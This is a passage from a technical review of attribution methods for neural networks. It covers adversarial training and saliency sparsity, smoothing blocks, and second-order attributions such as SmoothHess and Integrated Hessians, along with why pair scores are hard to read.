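Penalising squared derivatives encourages a model to spread its sensitivity over several features, since derivatives of (0.5, 0.5) incur half the penalty of (1, 0). With a penalty on absolute values, both incur the same penalty, so the model can become sensitive only to a feature that is slightly more informative than the others.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training, as the amount of data and the number of neurons go to infinity and ε goes to zero. The paper's experiments with deeper networks fit the theory. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training with a small ε gave sparser gradients and accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. Sparsity did not increase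 when the attack limited the total length of δ instead of the change to each pixel. A sparse map therefore partly reflects which attacks the developer chose to train against.

Robust networks also have saliency maps that follow the edges in the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with Swin transformers by correlating the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of saliency.

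| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | +0.56 |
| Reward for following edges | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 |

The training in the last row explicitly rewarded gradients that match the edges, and this alone made the network considerably more robust. A map that traces every outline in a photograph looks orderly but doesn't show what decided the prediction.

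None of these methods directly controls the irrelevant term that all the logits can share, because that term doesn't affect the loss.

### Adding a smoothing block

Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Their block takes a layer's feature map A, a stack of grids of activations, and computes

A + Conv(G(A))

where G blurs each grid over a 3 × 3 window and Conv is a learned mixture of the blurred grids. The idea is to damp rapid fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient. The unblurred A also passes through, so the network keeps its fine detail.

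They trained natural, adversarial and smoothed adversarial networks on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The measurements of the maps are averages over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when only one pixel has a nonzero score. For output-side stability, they divided the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and took the largest value among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Lower values mean greater stability. Each cell gives the natural, adversarial and smoothed adversarial results, in that order.

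| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
| Sparsity, plain gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Sparsity, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 |
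| Output-side stability, plain gradient | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| Output-side stability, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset, though only slightly on Imagenette, and the smoothing block preserved nearly all of the added sparsity. Adversarial training also improved input-side stability, the structural similarity between the maps of an image and a noisy copy, on all three datasets. The block improved it further, most clearly on Imagenette. Some of this improvement may come from the maps being less noisy, since noise alone lowers structural similarity.

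Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by how far performance drops after removing the highest-scoring pixels. By this measure, the smoothed adversarial networks had more faithful maps than the natural ones in every comparison except Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, where the score fell from 0.32 to 0.28. The largest relative gain was for the plain gradient on Imagenette, from 0.13 to 0.19.

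Adversarial training worsened output-side stability in every comparison. For the plain gradient, the smoothing block recovered about two thirds of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10.

How the measure is calculated could explain some of the deterioration. Adversarial training is designed to stop small perturbations from changing the output. If the map changes half as much as before but the logits change only a third as much, the measure gets 50% worse even though the map is steadier. The measure also divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original score, which penalises sparse maps because many of their scores are close to zero.

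The recovery is uncertain too. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a mean filter, which weights the whole 3 × 3 window equally. Their formula for the Gaussian filter's width makes it almost the same, with corner weights at most 5% below the centre weight. Yet for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, output-side stability was 8.56 with the Gaussian filter, 9.19 with no filter and 10.18 with the mean filter. On Imagenette, the mean filter did better than the Gaussian. Some of the apparent benefit of smoothing may therefore be variation between training runs.

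The loss of accuracy is much clearer. On Imagenette, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 29.2% with adversarial training and to 33.4% with the smoothing block. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. The Swin transformer on ImageNet lost only 7 percentage points with an ε four times as large, although it started from pretrained weights, while the Imagenette networks learned from scratch.

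### What people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each participant saw maps from all three networks for 20 Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which network was which. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

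The paper gives p-values but no standardised effect sizes. The last two columns below show estimates of these, calculated by dividing the difference between two mean ratings by their pooled standard deviation. This calculation ignores that the same people rated all the networks.

| Rating | Natural | Adversarial | Smoothed adversarial | Effect of adversarial training | Added effect of smoothing |
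|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 | 1.23 | 0.06 |

Adversarial training had a large effect on both ratings. Smoothing had a modest further effect on sufficiency and almost none on trust, although the paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for both. The best maps scored only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of participants found the smoothed adversarial map the most comprehensible, 27% chose the adversarial map and 15% chose the natural one.

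These ratings measure how people felt about the maps. No task had a right answer, so a participant could give a map the highest rating for sufficiency and still be wrong about how the network worked. The trust ratings show this problem, because participants gave the lowest ones to the most accurate network, which had an accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for the other two.

Participants praised the smoothed maps for matching the object and called the natural ones "too noisy". But a network may rely on the background, as the husky classifier did, and a map that reveals this will match the object poorly. A better test would have people predict each network's output on new images, as Colin and colleagues did. It could also include SmoothGrad maps of the natural network, to check whether retraining helps readers more than averaging does.

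### Explaining a model already in use

Retraining produces a new model, whose maps explain its own predictions rather than the original model's. On Imagenette, the accuracy gap between the smoothed adversarial network and the natural one means that their predictions must differ on at least 29.7% of the test images. For those images, the adversarial network's map would explain a prediction that the natural network did not make.

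Even when two networks agree, they may be sensitive to different parts of the image. Among the Swin transformers, the natural network's saliency was highest in flat areas, while the robust networks' saliency was highest near edges. Someone who used a robust network's map to explain the natural network would often look in the wrong place.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* suggests an approach that takes less computation. It keeps the usual training loss and uses a smoother activation function, which a developer can introduce before or after training. Making the change after training avoids retraining, but it still alters the function that the network computes. The new map explains the original model well only if the two functions behave alike around the input.

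## How second-order attributions are computed and what they add

Smoothing and retraining are both meant to make the gradient better reflect what a network does. Second-order attribution keeps the gradient and adds the input Hessian, which shows how each feature's slope changes as that feature or another one changes. In the max example, the gradient at A = (1.01, 1.00) is (1, 0), which doesn't show that the output depends on x2 instead of x1 once x1 drops by more than 0.01. The Hessian of a smoothed version of the network gives some indication of this nearby switch.

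### Slopes, curvatures and pairs

For a change Δ in the input, the second-order Taylor expansion of the logit is

S(x + Δ) ≈ S(x) + Σ_i g_i Δ_i + ½ Σ_i H_ii Δ_i² + Σ_(i<j) H_ij Δ_i Δ_j

where g is the gradient and H is the input Hessian. The slope terms g_i Δ_i are all that a first-order explanation uses. The curvature terms ½ H_ii Δ_i² show how a feature's slope changes as the feature itself moves. The pair terms H_ij Δ_i Δ_j matter only when two features move together, and they are what second-order methods report as interactions.

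Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) use this split in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* to judge how attribution methods divide up a prediction. Each slope or curvature term involves one feature, so it belongs to that feature. A pair term belongs only to its two features, and a method that gives one score per feature has to choose how to divide it between them. Second-order attribution can avoid that choice by reporting the pair term separately.

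The function f = x1 × x2 falls from 1 to 0 when both features go from 1 to 0. Each slope term is −1, so the slope terms alone give a change of −2. The pair term adds 1, which gives the correct change of −1. The slope terms count the same loss twice because each is calculated with the other feature held at 1.

An interaction in this sense is a property of the model. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that it does not depend on whether the two features are correlated in the data. A network can add two strongly correlated features without any interaction between them.

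### Getting a Hessian out of a ReLU network

A ReLU network's Hessian is zero everywhere except at the kinks, so it provides no curvature or pair terms. Averaging over noisy copies, which works for the gradient, does not help because the Hessian is zero for every copy.

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) avoid this problem by replacing every ReLU with softplus when they compute the explanation, which doesn't require retraining the network.

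Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, in *SmoothHess*, smooth the network's output instead of its neurons. They start from the function that SmoothGrad explains, the average logit over copies with Gaussian noise, and take its Hessian. They can't differentiate each copy twice, so they use a version of Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian averages:

H_ij = (1/σ²) × E[z_i × ∂S(x + z)/∂x_j]

Here z is the noise and σ is its standard deviation. Each noisy copy contributes the noise added to feature i multiplied by the slope for feature j. If copies with a higher x_i tend to have a larger slope for x_j, the average is positive. In a linear model the slope never changes and the noise averages to zero, so the interaction is zero, as it should be.

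An earlier version of the lemma required a continuously differentiable function, which rules out ReLU networks. Torop and colleagues proved that the average still equals the Hessian of the smoothed model for any function whose output never changes faster than some fixed rate. The procedure is short:

1. Draw n noise vectors and compute the gradient at each noisy copy.
2. Multiply every entry of the noise vector by every entry of the gradient, which gives a d-by-d table for each copy.
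3. Average the tables and divide by σ².
4. Average the result with its own transpose, so that the score for (i, j) equals the score for (j, i).

The same gradients also give the SmoothGrad map, so a user gets both from one set of backward passes.

In the max example with σ = 0.1, the Hessian at A has 2.81 on the diagonal and −2.81 off it. The negative pair score means that the two features substitute for each other. Raising x2 by 0.05, for instance, lowers the smoothed slope of x1 from 0.53 to 0.39, because x2 is now usually the larger of the two. For this small network, softplus gives a Hessian of the same form, with some number h on the diagonal and −h elsewhere:

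| Smoothing | h at A = (1.01, 1.00) | h at C = (1.20, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 19.7 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 2.81 | 1.04 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.01 | 22.0 | 0.00 |

The two methods agree closely here because the network has only one kink that matters. In deeper networks they can disagree. Torop and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a function equal to K × x1 × x2, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, where the four quadrants meet, SmoothHess gave a pair score of about 2.5, the average of the four values, at every noise level except the smallest. The softplus Hessian matched that average only over a narrow range of β. Softplus smooths each neuron separately, so it does not necessarily give equal weight to points on opposite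 sides of the input.

Equal weighting is reasonable, but the resulting average of 2.5 does not describe the interaction in any of the four quadrants, and it hides the strongly negative interaction in one of them.

The Gaussian version also makes the size of the neighbourhood explicit. Nearly all noisy copies lie about σ√d from the input, so a user can examine a radius r by setting σ = r/√d. A given β is harder to convert to a distance.

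*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) explains the variance of several networks' predictions, a common measure of uncertainty. Variance is built from squares and products of the networks' outputs, so it has a nonzero Hessian even inside a region where each network is linear. The second-order score for a pair of features is the covariance, across the networks, of their first-order scores. Suppose one network attributes its output of 1 to x1 and another attributes its output of 1 to x2. Each feature then contributes ¼ to the variance, and the two pair entries contribute −¼ each. The total is zero, which is correct because the two predictions are equal. The method needs no smoothing, but it explains why the networks' predictions differ, not what any one network computed.

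### Integrated Hessians

A Hessian describes the neighbourhood of an input. Janizek and colleagues wanted the second-order counterpart of Integrated Gradients, which divides up the whole difference between an input and a baseline. The Integrated Gradients score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so they apply Integrated Gradients to that function and ask how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, the result is

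Γ_ij = (x_i − x'_i)(x_j − x'_j) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × H_ij(x' + st(x − x')) ds dt

where x' is the baseline. For a feature paired with itself, the formula gains another term that contains the gradient.

Integrated Hessians satisfies interaction completeness, which means that all the scores, including both Γ_ij and Γ_ji for each pair, add up to f(x) − f(x'). The scores in row i also add up to the feature's Integrated Gradients score. Janizek and colleagues use this to define the main effect of a feature as a remainder:

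Γ_ii = IG_i − Σ_(j≠i) Γ_ij

If a feature interacts with nothing, its main effect is its whole Integrated Gradients score.

Exclusive or (XOR) is the standard example of why second-order attributions are needed. The output is high when exactly one of two features is on, and low when both are on or both are off. The function f = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 behaves this way. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero at (0, 0), because nothing has changed, and also at (1, 1), because the positive and negative slopes along the path from the baseline cancel. A reader cannot tell from the scores whether no features are active or two strong effects offset each other.

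Integrated Hessians distinguishes (0, 0), where every score is zero, from (1, 1), where each feature has a main effect of 0.5 and each of the two pair entries is −0.5. Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained on XOR. They add that the plain Hessian would have failed there, since the trained network is flat at all four corners and curves between them.

A feature's main effect can differ from what the feature would do alone. In the XOR formula, switching on x1 alone raises the output by 1, but its main effect at (1, 1) is 0.5. For f = x1 × x2 at (1, 1), all four scores are 0.25, so each feature has a positive main effect even though neither changes the output by itself from a baseline of zero. Both differences arise because integrating twice along a diagonal path puts half of a product into the main effects.

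Butler and colleagues generalise the construction. They treat attribution to feature i as an operation A_i that turns one function into another, and define second-order scores as A_i A_j f. With Integrated Gradients as the operation, this gives exactly Integrated Hessians, and applying the operation three times gives scores for triples. Adding up over one feature always recovers the scores of the order below. To check this, they fitted a smooth statistical model to 500 noisy samples of

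3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8

The second-order scores recovered the pairs that belong together, and the third-order scores recovered the triples. First-order scores were nearly identical whether computed directly or by adding up second-order scores.

There is also some evidence that the scores identify real interactions in neural networks. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on sums of 20 pairwise functions of ten features, removed the highest-scoring interactions from the data and retrained. Error rose faster when they ranked interactions with Integrated Hessians than with the plain Hessian or two other methods. An approximate version of the Shapley interaction index, which comes from game theory, performed similarly but took far more computation.

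Examples from language show information that single scores lack. DistilBERT, a small transformer, correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network classified the sentence as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In the phrase "painfully funny", DistilBERT gave "painfully" a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny". These individual examples illustrate the method but don't measure how often it gives a sensible answer.

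Torop and colleagues give an example in which a network's design limits which inputs can interact. They trained networks to predict a measure of lung function from exhalation curves interrupted by coughing. Points far apart on the curve interacted in a network whose convolutions covered 200 time steps, but only nearby points interacted when the convolutions covered 20, as the narrower design would suggest.

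### How much better the approximation gets

The four test cases from the max example show how the Hessian can help someone predict the decision. The other class again has a constant logit of 0.95. Both approximations below start from the real output at A, 1.01, and use σ = 0.1.

| Change from A | Actual output | Predicted from SmoothGrad | Predicted with the Hessian added |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 lowered to 0.90 | 1.00, no flip | 0.952, no flip | 0.969, no flip |
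| x1 lowered to 0.80 | 1.00, no flip | 0.899, flip | 0.961, no flip |
| x2 lowered to 0.80 | 1.01, no flip | 0.916, flip | 0.972, no flip |
| Both lowered to 0.90 | 0.90, flip | 0.905, flip | 0.905, flip |

With the Hessian, all four decisions are right instead of two, because the negative pair score reflects that lowering both features does more damage than lowering either one alone.

The improvement holds only for small changes in the input. If x1 drops to zero, the actual output is 1.00, but the quadratic approximation gives 1.91 because its squared term keeps growing. A linear approximation is also inaccurate at that distance, but the error of a quadratic one grows faster once it is out of range.

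Torop and colleagues measured the fit on real networks. They drew random points within a given radius of a test image and computed the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual logit. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Swish is another smooth activation that can replace ReLU.

| Approximation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
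| Raw gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| Softplus gradient | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.52 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| Swish gradient | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.60 |
| Swish gradient and Hessian | 0.011 | 0.33 | 7.9 |

These are squared errors. In logit units, the typical error at radius 0.25 falls from about 0.55 for the raw gradient to 0.11 with SmoothGrad, and to 0.03 with the Hessian added. Smoothing the gradient therefore reduces the error more than adding the Hessian does. The raw gradient's squared error also roughly quadruples whenever the radius doubles, as expected if the slope is wrong for the whole neighbourhood. Missing curvature would make the error grow faster.

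SmoothHess combined with SmoothGrad had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius that Torop and colleagues tried, and also on a ResNet-101. The error varied widely between images, though. For the best CIFAR-10 result, a mean error of 0.00098, the standard deviation across images was nearly five times the mean, so a few images account for much of the error. Using a Hessian can also make the error worse. With Swish at radius 1.00, it raised the error from 0.60 to 7.9, even though Torop and colleagues had chosen the amount of smoothing on separate validation images.

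A second test used the approximations to attack the network, since a good local model of a prediction can be used to find the small change that lowers it the most. On 200 CIFAR-10 images, attacks of length 0.1 left 69.0% of predictions unchanged with the raw gradient, 65.0% with SmoothGrad and 62.5% with SmoothHess added. At length 0.4 the figures were 34.0%, 17.0% and 15.0%. At length 1.0, SmoothGrad alone changed every prediction, while adding SmoothHess left 4.5% unchanged. The Hessian improved the attack by 2 to 2.5 percentage points at the two shorter lengths, but smoothing accounted for most of the gain here too.

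### The Hessian of the loss adds less

Years before SmoothHess, a different second-order method had given a more discouraging result. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, avoided the zero-Hessian problem by using the loss, which the softmax curves even where the logits are linear. Their method, CASO (context-aware second-order), searches for the change Δ that maximises

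∇L · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ − λ₁ Σ|Δ_i| − λ₂ ΣΔ_i²

and displays the size of each Δ_i as a saliency map. H is the Hessian of the loss L. The penalty with λ₁ pushes small entries to exactly zero, and the penalty with λ₂ keeps Δ from growing without limit. A companion method, CAFO, leaves out the Hessian term. CASO uses second derivatives, but its output is still one score per pixel and contains no scores for pairs.

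Setting λ₁ to zero isolates the effect of the Hessian and makes the CAFO map proportional to the gradient of the loss. The CASO map provably becomes almost parallel to this gradient when the network is confident and there are many classes. If the small remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, the softmax produces one direction of curvature far stronger than the rest, and in the input space this direction lines up with the loss gradient. Adding curvature along the gradient changes the map's overall brightness but not the pattern a viewer sees.

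Their measurements on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 agreed. The two maps were nearly the same when confidence was high and could differ substantially when it was low. A network with sigmoid functions showed a similar trend. Part of the agreement may come from the choice of λ₂, which they fixed at half the largest eigenvalue plus 10. At high confidence the loss is almost flat and its Hessian is tiny, so the constant 10 can outweigh the Hessian regardless of its direction.

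Singla and colleagues suggested that second-order maps might be more faithful at low confidence, but they did not test this or determine what happens with few classes. Their formula does settle the two-class case. With two classes, the loss Hessian of a ReLU network has only one direction of curvature, which is the same as the gradient's, so when λ₁ is zero the first- and second-order maps match at any level of confidence.

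This result is compatible with the large gains from SmoothHess because the two methods use different Hessians. The loss Hessian leaves out the kinks inside the network, so in the max example it shows no interaction between x1 and x2 at A, whereas SmoothHess shows one because it averages over the crease. When Torop and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images using the unsmoothed Hessian of the predicted probability, the attacks were about as weak as those using the raw gradient alone.

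The CASO and CAFO maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps. Singla and colleagues attributed this to the λ₁ penalty, which they described as accounting for groups of features. They increased λ₁ step by step and chose among the maps in which at least three quarters of the pixels were zero. They judged the improvement by eye and called quantitative evaluation an open problem.

The claim about groups is hard to support for CAFO. It leaves out the Hessian, so it maximises a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. The best Δ_i is the derivative for feature i moved towards zero by λ₁ and rescaled, or exactly zero if the derivative's magnitude is smaller than λ₁. The result is a thresholded gradient map, so its cleanliness cannot come from information about which pixels act together.

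### Whether second-order methods cure instability

Second-order attributions do not make gradient explanations stable. A second-order approximation can predict the output over a wider area, yet its scores can still change sharply between two similar inputs. The Hessian can be useful for showing readers that a gradient map is unstable, but it does not stabilize the map, and its own scores are also unstable.

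The sum rule for Integrated Hessians makes this precise. If a feature's Integrated Gradients score changes between two inputs, the absolute changes in its row of second-order scores must add up to at least as much. Summed over all features, the absolute changes in the second-order scores are therefore at least as large as those in the first-order scores. Butler and colleagues do not discuss instability, but this follows from the property they prove.

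The max example shows how a second-order explanation can still appear steadier. The table gives the scores at A with baseline (0, 0), which lies on the crease.

| Activation | Integrated Gradients | Pair score | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.51, 0.50) | −0.06 | (0.57, 0.56) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.49) | −0.63 | (1.15, 1.12) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.63, 0.38) | −5.94 | (6.57, 6.32) |
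| Softplus, β = 1,000 | (0.94, 0.07) | −11.5 | (12.5, 11.6) |
| ReLU | (1.01, 0) | 0 | (1.01, 0) |

In every row the scores add up to about 1, with the pair score counted twice. With β = 100, large positive main effects and a large negative interaction almost cancel. Moving to B swaps the two features, which changes the first-order scores by 49% of their total size and the second-order scores by only 2% of theirs. The absolute change is the same, but the percentage is smaller because the second-order scores are much larger.

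The smoothed Hessian has no sum rule, and its stability depends on where the input is. The table compares two steps of equal length with σ = 0.1. One crosses the crease from A to B, and the other goes from C to (1.19, 1.01), some distance from the crease. Each cell shows the change in the explanation as a share of its original size.

| Step | Raw gradient | Smoothed gradient | Smoothed Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
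| A to B | 141% | 11% | 0% |
| C to (1.19, 1.01) | 0% | 3.5% | 21% |

Near the crease, the Hessian is at its peak and hardly changes, so it is the steadiest of the three there, but it is the least steady on the slope of that peak. Reducing σ increases this instability more for the Hessian than for the gradient. Halving σ doubles the limit on how fast the smoothed gradient can change and quadruples the limit for the smoothed Hessian.

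No experiment described in this section measured how much second-order scores change when a real image changes slightly. Torop and colleagues measured fit and the strength of attacks, and they list sensitivity to small input changes among the remaining challenges. It is therefore unknown whether second-order explanations of trained networks are more or less stable in practice than first-order ones. Janizek and colleagues think their method is probably as open to deliberate manipulation as first-order methods. They describe a lender who wants to hide a model's dependence on race or gender, and advise leaving such explanations to impartial auditors.

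### Sampling, smoothing and computing cost

SmoothHess scores can change for the same input because the noise is sampled randomly. At A with σ = 0.1 and 50 noisy copies, the estimate of −2.81 is typically off by about 0.58, or a fifth of its size. Torop and colleagues found that using every noise vector twice, once as drawn and once with its sign reversed, can help. In the example, this lowers the typical error to about 0.43 with the same 50 gradients.

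The reversal matters more when the noise is small. At C with σ = 0.01, every copy has the same gradient and the true interaction is zero. An ordinary estimate from 50 copies would still typically be off by about 7, because the formula divides small random averages by σ². With reversed pairs, the noise cancels exactly and the estimate is zero. Torop and colleagues also prove that the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of features and inversely with the square of the permitted error. The constants in their bound depend on the network and the noise, so the bound does not give the number of copies to draw for a particular image.

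The amount of smoothing, set by σ, remains a choice however many noisy copies are averaged. In the max example, changing σ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the pair score at A by nearly 80. Changing σ can also change the score's sign. Torop and colleagues built a dataset in which x1 and x2 interact with a strength of 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. As they increased σ, SmoothHess moved from the first interaction to the second, while the softplus Hessian did not capture them. SmoothHess should change in this way because the two features reinforce each other at short range and oppose each other at long range. A pair score is therefore incomplete unless its noise level is reported with it.

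Integrated Hessians can also take more computation when the network is smoothed less. For a one-layer softplus network, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed to approximate the integral grows at most in proportion to dβ². Raising β from 10 to 100 to stay closer to the original ReLU network can therefore require up to 100 times as many points. In their applications, fewer than 300 points were enough for the scores to add up approximately, and about 50 were often enough.

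Storage is the harder limit. The Hessian for a 224 × 224 colour image has about 23 billion entries, or roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Singla and colleagues could decompose the loss Hessian for an ImageNet image in about 4 seconds, but only because its rank cannot exceed the number of classes, so they never had to store the full matrix. The rank of a smoothed logit Hessian has no such bound. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only its strongest eigenvectors, each the size of one image, but leave this to future work. Their image experiments used pictures of at most 32 × 32 pixels.

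## Why people find second-order attributions harder to read

A saliency map has one number per feature, and its reader only has to know that bright means important. A second-order attribution has a number for every pair of features, which for a large image is more than a computer can store in memory and far more than a person can read. There is also no obvious place to draw these numbers, and their signs and sizes are easy to misunderstand.

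### Too many numbers

With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

| Input | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence "this movie was not bad" | 5 words | 10 |
| A sentence of 20 words | 20 words | 190 |
| A 224 × 224 image, in patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 196 patches | 19,110 |
| The same image, by pixel | 50,176 pixels | 1.3 billion |
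| The same image, with three colour values per pixel | 150,528 values | 11.3 billion |

Reading the scores in the last row at one per second would take about 359 years. A saliency map of the same image also has too many scores to read one by one, but people see bright and dark areas instead of individual scores, because neighbouring scores form shapes.

The problem is smaller than the count implies if most pairs barely interact. In the lung-function network with narrow convolutions, for example, only nearby points on the curve interacted. But someone still has to choose which pairs to show, and the 1,000 strongest would be only one in every 11 million pairs.

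Predicting an output from second-order scores also takes more arithmetic. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) points out that even with first-order attributions, a person has to multiply each input by its score and add up the results. In its simulations, limiting the user's cognitive budget changed which kind of explanation worked best. With six features, a first-order prediction has six terms to add up, while the second-order Taylor expansion has 27 (six slopes, six curvatures and 15 pairwise interactions).

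In the max example, adding the Hessian gave the right decision in all four test cases, but a reader has to add up the terms to reach it. If x1 falls by 0.11 and x2 by 0.10, the slope terms lower the predicted output by 0.058 and 0.047, the curvature terms raise it by 0.017 and 0.014, and the pair term lowers it by 0.031. The three second-order terms almost exactly cancel, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from a glance at the pair score of −2.81.

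### Nowhere to draw them

Software can lay a saliency map over a photograph because each score belongs to one pixel. A pair score belongs to two pixels, so it has no single position in the image. A table with a row and a column for every pixel could show all the pair scores, but for a 224 × 224 image it would fill about 300 4K screens at one screen pixel per score. It would also break up the shapes in the photograph, because a pixel and the one directly below it would be 224 columns apart.

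Another option is to pick one pixel and colour all the others by how strongly they interact with it. This produces a readable picture, but there are 50,176 such pictures, one for each pixel, and the reader has to know which one to look at.

Research on graph reading suggests why attributions are harder to read without a picture. According to *Flexibility in data interpretation*, a graph can show a relationship between several data points as a single visual feature, such as the curve of a line, which a reader may take in as one unit. Tables lack these features or make them much harder to see.

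A drawing can still make second-order attributions readable when there are few features. Butler and colleagues draw each feature as a dot and each interaction as a line, with thicker lines for stronger interactions. They drew these graphs for three houses in Taipei, using a price model with six features, including the age of the house and its distance from the nearest metro station. Six features have at most 15 lines between them, but a 20-word sentence could have 190, which would make the drawing hard to read. Third-order scores are even harder to read. Butler and colleagues concede that the difference between a score that counts feature 1 twice and feature 2 once, and one that does the reverse, is not necessarily intuitive, and they suggest merging the two for display.

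The usual way to show non-experts an interaction is a heat map with one feature along each axis and the model's prediction as the colour. In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) note that such a map can show at most three features, and needs a 3D version for the third. A heat map of two features gives the prediction for every combination of their values, whereas a pair score condenses their interaction into one number.

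### A sign with several meanings

On a first-order map, a positive score means that a feature raises the output. A positive score for a pair means only that the two features' combined effect on the output is greater than the sum of their separate effects, so the reader can't tell from it whether either feature raises the output.

Janizek and colleagues found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, which reflects that "not" reverses the negative meaning of "bad". A reader used to saliency maps would misread the positive interaction as a sign that both words are praise.

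The same network also had positive interactions between several negative adjectives describing the same noun. Janizek and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since each additional negative adjective matters less once the phrase is clearly negative. So a positive pair score can mean that one word reverses another or that two words repeat each other. If the software explained the score for a negative review instead, both signs would flip.

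Negative pair scores are just as ambiguous. The table shows three small functions in which each feature is either off (0) or on (1). The scores come from Integrated Hessians at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Function | Output with neither, one or both on | Pair score | Main effect of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 − x1x2 | 0, 1, 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − x1x2 | 0, 0.5, 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
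| −x1x2 | 0, 0, −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the top row, the features are redundant because either one is enough. In the middle row, each feature helps alone, but together they cancel out, as in exclusive or. In the bottom row, neither feature has an effect alone, but together they do harm. All three rows have the same pair score, so a reader must combine it with the main effects to tell them apart.

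### What a main effect measures

Main effects look familiar because there is one per feature, and software can show them as a bar chart or heat map. But separating out the interactions changes what the bars mean.

Take a made-up model of how much a patient improves on two drugs, f = x1 − 3x1x2, where each feature is 1 if the patient takes that drug. Drug 1 helps on its own, drug 2 does nothing on its own, and the combination is harmful. For a patient who takes both, each drug's contribution has at least four reasonable measures:

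| Measure | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of taking it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of adding it to the other drug | −2 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients score | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Main effect from Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Drug 1 has a negative first-order score and a positive main effect. A reader who compared the two bar charts without knowing the definitions would think the methods gave contradictory results about the model. Drug 2 has a main effect of −0.75 even though it does nothing alone, because half of the product term stays in the main effects.

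Training in statistics could make the confusion worse. In an experiment with two factors, a factor's main effect is its average effect over the levels of the other factor. For drug 1, this is the average of 1 and −2, or −0.5. That matches the Integrated Gradients score but has the opposite sign from the "main effect" in Integrated Hessians.

### Scores that change with the settings

Second-order scores can depend more strongly on the baseline or noise level than first-order explanations do, and they involve more choices.

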